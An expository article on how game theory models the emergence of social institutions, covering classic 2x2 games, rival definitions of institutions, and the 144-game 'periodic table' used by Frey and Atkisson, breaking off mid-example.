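# Modelling the emergence of social institutions with spaces of games

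## Why does game theory usually study one interaction at a time?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and it has since spread through economics, biology, political science and philosophy. A game is a description of who chooses, what each may choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. Theorists usually take one game, hold its rules fixed, and work out how people will act in it. A smaller number of theorists start with a set of possible games and study how people move from one to another. They aim to model how social institutions, such as property rights or the rules of a shared fishery, emerge and change.

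The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game, illustrates what the usual approach leaves out. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the model predicts that both will confess, although both would prefer the outcome if they both stayed silent. The model predicts behaviour inside the game, but it does not explain how the suspects came to face such an offer or how they might get out of it.

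The omission does little harm for two people in jail, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) argued in *Reflections on the Commons* that it does a lot of harm elsewhere. Policy analysts had used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that herders and fishers would ruin any shared resource unless the state took control of it or divided it into private property. In Ostrom's view, they had carried over an assumption that made sense only for the prisoners, who cannot change the district attorney's terms. People who share a pasture can sometimes change theirs by meeting, agreeing on limits and watching each other's herds.

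### Payoffs, dominant choices and equilibria

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, and the game is then called an ordinal game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example in which the numbers 3, 2 and 1 express the same preferences among three things as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, because both sets rank the things in the same order. In an ordinal game with four possible outcomes, 4 stands for a player's best outcome and 1 for the worst.

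Ostrom's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has two herders and a meadow that can feed L animals. Each herder either keeps to half of L or grazes as many animals as will sell at a profit. If both hold back, each makes 10 units of profit, and if neither does, both make nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 unit and the other makes 11. Overgrazing therefore earns 11 instead of 10 if the other herder holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the other overgrazes. This makes it a dominant choice, meaning one that is better for a player whatever the other does. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so 11, 10, 0 and −1 can be replaced with the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1.

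Many games have no dominant choice. For these, Nash (1951) introduced a broader idea in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Joint overgrazing is a Nash equilibrium because a herder who cut back alone would see their payoff fall from 0 to −1. This example also shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

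The Prisoner's Dilemma often appears beside two other games, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, call these three the most famous and well-studied models of collective action with two players and two choices. The games look very similar when their payoffs are written as ranks. In each pair below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

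| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both defect | both cooperate; both defect | one cooperates, the other defects (two ways) |

Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is best for both, and neither gains by deserting a partner who hunts it. But a hunter who expects the other to go after a hare does better to do the same. Both players therefore prefer the same one of the two equilibria, but it is hard to reach without trust. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or keep straight (defect). Each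 wants to keep straight while the other swerves, but if both keep straight, both get their worst outcome. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other keeps straight, and the drivers disagree about which is better.

All the equilibria in the table are pure, meaning that each player makes one definite choice. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players choose at random, here with probability one half for each side. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, which may be mixed.

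Chicken has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and the mixed one depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on their ranks. If the ranks in the table were actual payoffs and the other driver swerved with probability p, swerving would give an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), and keeping straight would give 4p + 1(1 − p). These are equal when p = 1/2. If the best payoff were 10 instead of 4, the outcomes would keep the same order, but the two averages would be equal at p = 1/8.

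Few people toss a coin before deciding, so it is unclear what such a probability describes. The economist Roger Myerson (1992), in *Value of Game Theory*, interprets it as a prediction that players will act on small private considerations, which the model omits and the other players cannot see.

### Why the single game became the standard unit

A small game isolates one mechanism. Myerson gives the example of auctions, where real bidders may not know how many auctions are still to come or how much money their rivals have, and may dislike risk. He prefers to study a sequence of simpler models, each illustrating the effect of one or two factors, rather than one model that includes them all.

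The three games in the table are useful in this way. An overgrazed pasture and an abandoned stag hunt can look alike because nobody cooperates in either, but the cause is temptation in the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and doubt about the other person in the second, a Stag Hunt. The right remedy depends on the cause. Bruns and Kimmich point out that enforced rules with punishments may help in some dilemmas but be counterproductive where people only need to coordinate.

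Small games are also easy to solve. With two players and two choices each, it takes four comparisons to find every pure equilibrium, because each player compares their two choices once for each choice the other could make. The work increases quickly in larger games. Nash illustrated the theory with a three-player poker game that had one-card hands and only two kinds of card, high and low. After ruling out inferior choices, Nash still had to solve simultaneous equations for four unknown probabilities. The solution showed, for example, that the first player should open on a high card about 31 per cent of the time. Nash thought that much more complex games might be solvable only by approximate computation.

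Games grow quickly as players and stages are added. If n players have two choices each, there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and each outcome needs a payoff for every player, so the game has n × 2ⁿ payoffs. That is 8 payoffs for two players, 24 for three, and 10,240 for ten. Adding stages also multiplies the outcomes. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can end in 4 ways, two rounds in 16, and ten rounds in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. The number of possible plans grows even faster. A complete plan for two rounds specifies a first move and a reply to each of the four possible first-round results, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 plans. For three rounds, each player has 2²¹, or more than two million. Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021), in *Composing games into complex institutions*, add that the number of equilibria grows along with the number of outcomes, so a large game can take a lot of work to write down and still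 predict very little.

Theorists also study large groups, but usually by assuming that the members are interchangeable. In the public goods game, each player either keeps an endowment or puts it into a common pot, which grows by some factor before the players share it equally. Suppose ten players have one coin each and the pot triples. A contributed coin returns only 0.3 coins to its owner, so each player does better by keeping it whatever the others do, even though everyone would end up with three coins if all ten gave. The model is tractable because only the number of contributors matters, which leaves 11 cases to analyse instead of 1,024 combinations of choices. But the players cannot differ, so the model excludes, for example, farmers at the head of an irrigation canal who can take water before it reaches the farmers at the tail.

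A theorist can still write a change of rules into an ordinary game, for example by adding an opening stage in which the players vote on the rules and treating the vote and everything after it as one long game. Frey, Hedges and colleagues, who want new tools for large games, admit that these tools overcome no formal limitation of classical game theory. But writing rule changes into an ordinary game is difficult in practice, because the theorist has to list in advance every rule the players might adopt and write out the game that would follow from each.

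### What repeated and evolutionary games add

Game theorists have long studied what happens when the same people meet again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium required both players to defect in every round, but they did not. Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a single round. He also distinguished games with a known last round from games in which another round is always possible.

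If the players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in it, so both defect. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that real people would reason backwards through a hundred moves. If the game may always continue, memory of earlier rounds can support cooperation. Myerson imagines police who keep arresting the same two suspects on charges that carry up to six days in jail. Confessing takes one day off a suspect's own expected term and adds five to the other's. If both stay silent, each serves one day, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves six.

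Suppose that each suspect stays silent until the other confesses, and from then on always confesses. Let d be the probability, after each arrest, that there will be another. If both always stay silent, each serves an expected 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) days. A suspect who confesses now serves no days for this arrest and five for every later one, an expected total of 5d/(1 − d). Silence is at least as good whenever d is 1/5 or more, so even a modest chance of meeting again is enough to make it worthwhile. Where other people can see how someone has played, reputation can have the same kind of effect among strangers.

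Unfortunately, the same repeated game has many other equilibria. The suspects could always confess, or, in an equilibrium Myerson describes, cooperate when they are innocent and confess when they are guilty. Which equilibrium they play depends partly on whether they see each other as comrades or rivals. Myerson leaves the question of which one they play to psychology and anthropology.

Evolutionary game theory replaces the reasoning players with a population whose members meet and play. Strategies that earn more become more common, through reproduction or learning. If the Stag Hunt payoffs in the table are treated as amounts and a share x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters average 1 + 3x and hare hunters 2 + x. Stag hunting therefore spreads if more than half the population already does it, and dies out if fewer than half do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with x as the share of cooperators,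 cooperators average 1 + 2x and defectors 2 + 2x. Defectors always average 1 more, so cooperation disappears.

Behaviour can change a great deal in these models, but the payoffs normally stay as the theorist set them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the jail terms are the same in the hundredth round as in the first. A population playing the game can go from nearly all cooperators to all defectors, but its members cannot turn the game into a Stag Hunt.

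### Behavioural and institutional evolution

Seth Frey, a communication scholar, and Curtis Atkisson, an anthropologist, set out to relax that assumption in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* (2020). They distinguish behavioural evolution, where people change how they act in a game with fixed rules, from institutional evolution, where the game itself changes. "Evolution" here means gradual change and need not involve genes. Evolutionary game theory typically follows a population whose make-up shifts, whereas Frey and Atkisson follow a few persistent players who alter the game they are in.

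A fishery that Ostrom describes, drawing on work by Fikret Berkes, illustrates the distinction. In the early 1970s, the roughly 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey were competing for the best spots, at times violently. If some of them had started setting out earlier, or giving way to avoid a fight, that would have been behavioural evolution. Instead, members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out new rules by trial and error. The fishers now list the usable sites, draw lots for them every September, and move along by one site each day. Anyone who goes to a good spot on the wrong day will find the fisher entitled to it already there and ready to defend it, with everyone else's support. Grabbing a spot brings less benefit than it used to, so the fishers are playing a different game. Ostrom does not assume that every group can do this, and also describes cases in which people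 tried and failed.

One could also describe the rotation at Alanya as a new equilibrium in a single, very large fishing game that already existed. Whether that description is better depends on how one defines an institution, and game theorists disagree about the definition. Frey and Atkisson treat the game itself as the institution, so for them a new institution is a new game, and a theory of institutional change needs many games.

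A collection of this kind is a space of games, and researchers in several disciplines had studied such spaces before Frey and Atkisson. When Frey and Atkisson (2019) first posted *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes*, they began the abstract by saying that individual games are the normal way to model isolated types of interaction, but that "larger spaces of games" can help to model how those interactions change. That sentence was no longer in the abstract when the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* published the paper in December 2020, although the model still had a "game space".

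A space of games is a set of possible games with a rule for which games are close to each other or how to join them. Frey and Atkisson link similar games, so that a small change in payoffs leads from one to the next. Frey, Hedges and colleagues join games so that the result of one can feed into another or determine which game comes next.

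## Is an institution a set of rules or a way of playing?

Whether a change of game counts as the emergence of an institution depends on what an institution is, and social scientists have two main accounts. On the equilibrium account, an institution is a stable pattern of behaviour within a game. One game can support several such patterns, and a new institution emerges when people settle into a different pattern, even if the game stays the same. On the rules account, the institution is the game itself, so a new institution emerges only when the game changes.

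The equilibrium account goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on conventions. Drivers do not much care whether they keep left or right as long as everyone does the same. Both patterns are equilibria, and a country's convention is the one its drivers have settled on. Economists such as Andrew Schotter and Peyton Young later used the idea to explain institutions more generally.

The economist Douglass North gave the most popular version of the rules account in 1990, calling institutions the "rules of the game" in a society. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* quotes a passage in which North includes unwritten codes of conduct as well as formal rules. *On the Notion of Social Institutions* (Carmona, 2002) contrasts this view with that of Schotter, who argued in 1981 that the rules only describe the game, and that institutions are the conventions of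 behaviour people settle into when they play it.

### One border described in two ways

In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) imagine two groups of herders, named after the Nuer and the Dinka of East Africa. The Nuer graze their cattle north of a river and the Dinka graze theirs to the south. When the river dries up, cattle can walk across, and each group has to choose whether to graze each patch of land or hold back. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is the Nuer's and the second is the Dinka's.

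| | Dinka graze | Dinka hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer hold back | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both groups graze the same patch, they fight, which is the worst outcome for both. This is a version of Chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in which one group grazes and the other gives way, but the groups are alike, so neither has a reason to always give way. If each group tossed a coin to decide whether to graze, they would fight over a quarter of the patches and leave another quarter ungrazed. Each group would get an average payoff of 1, the same as it would get by never grazing.

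The herders do better if they pay attention to the old river bed. Suppose the Nuer graze only the patches north of it and the Dinka graze only those south of it. If half the patches lie on each side, each group gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. Neither group gains by departing from this plan on its own. If the Nuer grazed everywhere, they would get 2 in the north and 0 in the south, an average of 1, and if they grazed nowhere they would also get 1.

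Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The players tie their choices to an event or fact outside the original game, and the result is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes these conditional choices. A coin would also work if someone tossed it in public and announced which group should graze. The two private coins fail because neither group can see how the other's coin landed.

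On the equilibrium account, a simple form of property emerges in the valley when the herders start to decide where to graze by which side of the river bed a patch is on. The grass, the cattle and the harm a fight would do don't change. The same valley could have supported other institutions. The Nuer could graze on sunny days and the Dinka on cloudy ones, or each group could take the other's side of the river. Guala and Hindriks think each group would choose its own side because it had always grazed there. But they concede that game theorists cannot say which signals people will notice, and leave that question to history, psychology and biology.

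To describe the border as a change of game, suppose instead that the groups agree on a fine. Anyone who grazes on the wrong side has to hand over some animals, at a cost of 1.5. On a northern patch, the payoffs become:

| | Dinka graze | Dinka hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, −1.5 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer hold back | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The Dinka now do better by holding back, whatever the Nuer do, so the Nuer can graze safely. On a southern patch the roles are reversed. Each patch has only one equilibrium, and each group again averages 1.5. On the rules account, the institution emerged when the groups adopted the fine, because the fine replaced one game with another.

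Someone watching the valley would see the same cattle in the same places in both versions. The versions differ in what would happen if a Dinka herder crossed the river bed, which no herder does in equilibrium. In *Institutions, rule-following and conditional reasoning*, Hédoin (2018) uses cases like this to argue that people take part in an institution by following rules, and that its nature, stability and way of changing all depend on how they reason about things that do not occur. Since this reasoning is not directly visible in behaviour, Hédoin concludes that social scientists cannot understand institutions by studying behaviour alone.

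### Rules in equilibrium

Guala and Hindriks think the two accounts describe the same thing from different points of view. In the first version, an outside observer sees a regularity, with Nuer cattle in the north and Dinka cattle in the south, while a Nuer herder sees an instruction to graze if the land is north and hold back if it is south. The equilibrium consists of two conditional plans, and each plan is also a rule for the people who follow it.

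*Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014), a companion paper, defines institutions as rules in equilibrium. People must be able to state the rules in words or other symbols, and nobody can gain by being the only one to break them. Hindriks and Guala also require a coordination problem that people solve by tying their choices to a shared signal. This excludes many equilibria, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player defects without needing to think about the other. In Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together can be an institution, but hunting hares separately cannot, since a hare hunter can ignore what everyone else does.

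They added the requirement about words and symbols because of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria*. Males compete for patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they mate. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two fight briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. This is a correlated equilibrium much like the herders' border, with "who got here first" as the signal. But the butterflies can use only that signal, whereas people can think of another rule, describe it to each other and switch to it.

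The philosopher John Searle has a third account, in which institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when squirrel pelts counted as money in medieval Finland. Hindriks and Guala argue that such rules only give a name to part of an ordinary rule. For example, "whoever occupies land first may use it" becomes "whoever occupies land first owns it" and "an owner may use the land", and people behave the same way under either wording. Searle did not accept this. His reply, *Status functions and institutional facts*, defines institutions as systems for creating and maintaining statuses, such as being money or being a citizen. For Searle, an institution emerges when people collectively accept a status.

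The synthesis still leaves some choice between the two original accounts. The border is an equilibrium of the larger game, in which the herders consider the side of the river, but not of the smaller one. One could therefore say that the herders changed games when they thought of the new plans. Lewis's followers could answer that the river bed was always visible and the herders only started to use it. Both descriptions fit the first version of the story. The second version is harder to describe as a mere change of behaviour, because the fine changes what a trespasser gets.

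### Where the beliefs come from

A herder could know every payoff in the first table and still not know whether to graze, because the best choice depends on what the other group will do. The economic historian Avner Greif discusses this problem in *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*. One of Greif's cases is the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who did business through agents. In one equilibrium, merchants hired agents and the agents dealt honestly. In another, merchants hired nobody, and agents would have cheated if hired. A merchant could not work out which equilibrium to expect by reasoning about the game alone.

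Greif argues that people learn what to expect through shared social rules, which they pick up from parents, priests, laws and stories. These rules describe how a situation works and what the people in it can do, and they publicly signal how others will behave. Each person takes the rules as given and responds to them, so the herders do not need to calculate an equilibrium if everyone in the valley grows up knowing whose land is whose.

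A society cannot make just any rule work in this way. Greif notes that the sociologist Émile Durkheim had already defined institutions as beliefs and modes of behaviour that a collectivity establishes, but had set no limit on what those beliefs could be. Game theory provides one. A rule can last only if each person, given what they know and want, finds it best to follow the rule when they expect others to. Their behaviour then confirms the belief that produced it, so a Dinka herder who expects to meet Nuer cattle in the north will meet them there.

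Greif finds support in a mathematical result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They studied players who meet repeatedly, know their own payoffs but not anyone else's, and start with guesses about how the others will play. If those guesses give positive probability to what actually happens, the players eventually learn to predict each other, and their behaviour settles into an equilibrium or something close to one. Shared rules could plausibly be the source of such guesses, but the theorem does not show that they are. It also assumes that the players already understand their situation in the same way.

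This makes it harder to treat beliefs as a detail added after the rules. Two valleys could have identical land, cattle and payoffs but different expectations about who gives way. On Greif's view they would have different institutions, while a theorist who defines the institution as the game would have to say they have the same one.

### Hurwicz's game forms

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on how to design rules, wanted to study rules separately from people's preferences. *Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (Hurwicz, 1996) defines an institution as a family of game forms. A game form specifies what each player may do and what physical or social outcome follows from each combination of choices, but not how much anyone likes those outcomes. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), illustrates the difference between outcomes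 and payoffs with the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush's victory was the outcome, and the payoffs were how people felt about it.

Let s be a combination of choices, one for each player, and let h(s) be the outcome that follows. The game form consists of the available choices and the function h. If uᵢ(z) is the value player i places on outcome z, then player i's payoff from s is uᵢ(h(s)). Replacing h with these payoffs turns the game form into a game.

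Hurwicz left payoffs out because people cannot legislate them directly. A parliament can forbid a choice or attach a new consequence to it, which changes the game form. It can change payoffs only by changing what happens to people. Hurwicz treated preferences, along with resources and technology, as part of the environment in which the institution operates.

Suppose disease kills most of the Dinka's cattle, so they no longer want the northern grass. Their payoffs change, and so the game changes. But the groups have not changed the rule about trespassing, and it would be odd to say that the disease gave them a new institution. Under Hurwicz's definition, the institution stays the same, because trespassing still brings the same fine.

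Hurwicz needed a family of game forms because a rule or a law usually leaves many details open. The herders' border does not determine how many cattle each group may keep, who watches the river bed, or whether a trespasser pays in cows or goats. Each way of settling all these details gives a different game form, and the border exists in all of them. Carmona similarly points out that we would say two societies had the same legal code if they forbade the same acts and punished them in the same way, even if their members did quite different things within the law.

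Carmona, whose dissertation committee included Hurwicz, nevertheless defined an institution as a family of strategies, and argued that this definition could serve the same purpose as Hurwicz's. A fine, for example, exists only if somebody collects it. If the theorist includes the collectors as players, "trespassers pay a fine" describes how the collectors play and is no longer a rule of the game. The only fixed rules left are the laws of physics and other facts about the environment. This lets the theorist ask whether the collectors have any reason to do their job, a problem that Hurwicz also took up in his Nobel lecture.

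Hurwicz did not agree that Carmona's framework was general enough to include game forms. According to Carmona, Hurwicz thought the two approaches modelled different kinds of emergence. In an endlessly repeated game, institutions grow out of the play of the people who live under them, while in the theory of designed rules they come from outside or from a sequence of games that different groups play. Hurwicz spent much of his last twenty years trying to model institutions and how they change. The front matter to *Mechanisms and Institutions*, part of his collected papers, describes that attempt as unfinished.

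### Modelling how rules evolve

Simon Powers, a computer scientist, used Hurwicz's idea to model cultural evolution, the change in what people learn from each other and pass on. In *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, he treats an institution as a political game form. The players' choices are messages, such as proposals about how to punish cheats, and the outcomes are rules. These rules then govern an economic game, such as a public goods game, in which the players earn their material payoffs.

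Powers thinks the two older definitions both make institutional change hard to explain. If institutions are the rules of economic life, the theorist still needs a model of how those rules arise. If they are equilibria, the theorist must explain how a group gets from one equilibrium to another. In the models Powers criticises, groups move through random drift followed by competition between groups, in which one group may replace another entirely. These models predict long periods without change and then sudden jumps. Powers points out that much real change is gradual, as in the irrigation systems of southern Spain, where users adjusted their rules by trial and error over about a thousand years. This is good evidence against those models but weaker evidence against the equilibrium definition, since its supporters could adopt a different theory of how groups move between equilibria.

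Powers also built a simulation in which rules and behaviour evolve together. In each generation, 750 individuals form random groups of 15. A cooperator gives up 0.1 to produce 0.9 units of a public good, while a defector gives up nothing and produces nothing. A cooperator gets back at most 0.9/15 = 0.06 from their own contribution, less than the 0.1 they gave up, so without rewards or punishments cooperation would almost disappear.

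Individuals also inherit preferences about how much of the public good the group should share among everyone and how to divide the rest between rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. Each group adopts the average of its members' preferences and then plays the public goods game under the resulting rules. Individuals who do well leave more offspring, who inherit their behaviour and preferences with occasional mutations.

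A tenth of the resources a group spends on rewards and punishments is lost. If a group puts a fraction q of its public good into rewards and spends nothing on punishment, each cooperator therefore receives 0.9 × 0.9 × q = 0.81q. When q is above about 12 per cent, this exceeds the cost of 0.1, and cooperators do better than defectors in the same group.

In a run of 50,000 generations, the groups shared out most of the public good but usually kept back enough to sustain cooperation. Sometimes they came to set aside almost nothing for incentives and cooperation collapsed, but it soon recovered. They relied mainly on rewards, even when nearly everyone cooperated. This differs from the policy earlier researchers had calculated to be best, which was to switch to punishment once cooperation was common because that would take fewer resources. Powers let the policy evolve instead of calculating the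 best one.

The simulation shows that rules can evolve to support cooperation when everyone's preferences count equally. It is less informative about deliberate rule-making, which Powers most wants to capture, because the simulated individuals inherit their preferences and never bargain, and the averaging rule is fixed. Powers acknowledges that better models of bargaining are needed, and suggests that an earlier "constitutional" game form could determine how a group makes its rules.

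### Unused rules and circular explanations

The rules account has trouble with rules that nobody follows. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to apply it for a long time, but it was still in force in 2010, when ten ministers proposed repealing it. They also discuss American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, where many people drive at up to 75. The police may ignore drivers slightly over the limit, fine some faster drivers, and stop everyone who reaches 75. Drivers then have a reason to stay below 75 and the police have a reason to leave them alone, so the effective limit is an equilibrium that differs from the written rule.

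In *On defining institutions*, Hodgson (2015) defends the rules account by narrowing it to systems of rules in actual or potential use in a community. An authority's declaration alone is not enough, which excludes the trouser ban. The speed limit is a less clear case because people can use a rule without obeying it. Many drivers exceed 65, but the police still use that number when they decide whom to stop.

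Hodgson also objects to defining anything by what it happens to be doing. A bird is still a bird when it sits on a branch, and a firm still exists when all its workers are on holiday. The herders' border would presumably survive a season in which both groups took their cattle elsewhere. This objection is strong against defining institutions as observed behaviour, but weaker against defining them as equilibria. In game theory, a strategy also covers what a player would do in situations that never arise, so the herders can keep their strategies while they are away.

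Hodgson adds that stable market prices are equilibria, yet nobody calls a price an institution. Hindriks and Guala accept that many equilibria are not institutions, which is why they add further conditions. The two positions are fairly close, since Hodgson counts only rules that people use, and Hindriks and Guala count only equilibria that people can express as rules. They still disagree about a rule that people are using but will soon abandon, such as a fine that proves too much trouble to collect. Hodgson can call it an institution, but Hindriks and Guala cannot, because it is not in equilibrium. Carmona deliberately allows such cases to ask which institutions would last. A theory of institutional change seems to need them, since some new rules fail.

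Frey and Atkisson raise the main objection to the equilibrium account. They argue that if an institution is a pattern of behaviour, it becomes difficult to describe how institutions affect behaviour. Suppose someone says that the border keeps Dinka cattle in the south. If the border is just the pattern of Dinka cattle staying in the south, the statement explains the pattern by citing the pattern itself.

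Greif's work suggests that the explanation is not circular for any one person, because the border affects each herder through beliefs about what the other herders will do. One can also compare two patterns in the same game. The herders fight over a quarter of the patches when they toss private coins, and over none when they respect the border. But this comparison works only while the game stays the same. If the herders introduce a fine, the equilibrium theorist has to expand the game to include the collectors and every other fine the herders might have chosen.

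Frey and Atkisson avoid this by treating simple games as "toy institutions" and the space of possible games as the environment around them. They need a separate assumption about how people will play each game, since a game can have more than one equilibrium. They also keep the payoffs that Hurwicz left out, because their players choose between games by comparing their payoffs in each. A move from one game to another in their model could therefore represent a new fine or a change in how much the Dinka want the northern grass, and the payoffs alone do not show which.

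## What is a space of games?

The best-studied space of games contains only games with two players, two choices per player, and payoffs written as ranks. Frey and Atkisson use it as the set of institutions that people can move between. It leaves out most of social life, but it is small enough for a theorist to list every game in it and work out which are close to each other.

### Counting the games

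Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes. Each player ranks them from 4 down to 1, with no ties. A player has 4 candidates for the best outcome, then 3 for the second best and 2 for the third, so there are 4! = 24 possible rankings. Any ranking by one player can be paired with any ranking by the other, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables.

Many of these tables describe the same situation. If player A chooses the row and player B the column, it makes no difference whether "cooperate" is the top row or the bottom one. Swapping the rows, the columns, both or neither gives four tables for each game, so the 576 tables represent 144 different games.

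The count falls further if the players are also treated as interchangeable. Twelve of the 144 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choices and payoffs. The other 132 form 66 pairs, and the two games in a pair differ only in which player has which role. Counting each pair once gives 12 + 66 = 78 games, the number that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer reached in 1966. Frey and Atkisson keep all 144, which makes sense for institutions because people care which of them has the better position.

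Most of the 144 games are simpler than the famous ones. A has a better reply to each of B's two choices, and in half of A's 24 rankings the same reply is better against both, so A has a dominant choice. The same is true of B. Both players therefore have a dominant choice in a quarter of the games (36), and exactly one player does in half of them (72). Each of these 108 games has one pure equilibrium, because a player with a dominant choice makes it and the other player gives the best reply.

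In the remaining 36 games, neither player has a dominant choice. Eighteen of them have two pure equilibria, as in Stag Hunt and Chicken, and the other 18 have none, as in Matching Pennies. Frey and Atkisson found the same shares by checking every game.

There are also 36 win-win games, in which both players rank the same outcome best. B's best outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, so it matches A's in one game out of four. Frey and Atkisson point out that this is more than most people would guess. Game theorists have paid little attention to these games because they mostly require no strategy, but Frey and Atkisson think most everyday dealings between people are just as undramatic.

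### Neighbours and distance

A list of games becomes a space once there is a rule for which games are close. Goforth and Robinson's 2005 book *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* treats two games as neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks in one player's payoffs turns one game into the other. Each player has three such swaps (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4), so every game has six neighbours. The distance between two games is the smallest number of swaps that turns one into the other.

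The Prisoner's Dilemma has three neighbours that differ from it in A's ranks:

| A's ranks that change places | Resulting game | What happens in equilibrium | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Asymmetric dilemma | both defect | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Total Conflict | both defect | 3, 2 |
| 1 and 2 | Called Bluff | A cooperates, B defects | 2, 4 |

The other three neighbours are the same games with the players' roles swapped. In Total Conflict, A and B rank the four outcomes in opposite orders, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. In Called Bluff, A now likes joint defection least, so A cooperates and B gets its best outcome by defecting. None of the six neighbours gives both players a higher-ranked equilibrium outcome than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

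### The periodic table of games

Goforth and Robinson arranged the 144 games in a grid of twelve rows and twelve columns, which they called a periodic table. To place a game, one swaps its rows and columns as needed until A's best outcome, ranked 4, is on the right and B's is at the top. A's 4 can then be in either of two cells, and A's other ranks can fill the remaining cells in six ways, so A has twelve possible patterns, as does B. The sociologist Bryan Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, draws the grid so that games in the same row share A's pattern and games in the same column share B's. The twelve symmetric games run along the diagonal from the lower left to the upper right.

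The grid has four quarters, or layers, of 36 games each. The lower left quarter contains the win-win games. In the upper right quarter, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the players' best outcomes are in diagonally opposite cells of the payoff table. In the other two quarters, the best outcomes share a row or a column but not a cell.

Swapping a player's 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, leaves both 4s in place, so the new game is in the same quarter. If one player alternates these two swaps, the sixth leads back to the starting game. Each quarter therefore wraps around from top to bottom and from side to side, like the surface of a doughnut. These swaps give each game four neighbours, one on each side. Swapping a player's 3 and 4 always leads to a different quarter. Each game has two neighbours of this kind, but a flat grid has no room for them beside it. Frey and Atkisson warn that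 some neighbouring games therefore look far apart on the page.

Few of the asymmetric games had established names. In *Names for Games*, Bruns (2015) used the symmetric games as coordinates and named every other game after the two whose ranks it combines. Called Bluff, for example, is Prisoner's Dilemma × Chicken, because one player has the ranks of a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other has those of Chicken. Twelve names are therefore enough for all 144 games, and a reader can find any game in the table from its name.

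### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to a win-win game

Frey and Atkisson adapt an example from Bruns to show how two people could leave a Prisoner's Dilemma in three swaps. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Asymmetric dilemma | Stag Hunt | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap just made | none | A's 3 and 4 | B's 3 and 4 | A's 1 and 2 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
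| A cooperates, B defects | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Pure equilibria | both defect | both defect | both cooperate; both defect | both cooperate |
| Equilibrium payoffs | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4); (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

After the first swap, A would rather cooperate with B than exploit B. But defecting is still B's dominant choice, and A's best reply is to defect too, so the equilibrium payoffs stay at (2, 2). Players who judge a game only by their equilibrium payoffs have no reason to take this step, which benefits them only if another step follows.

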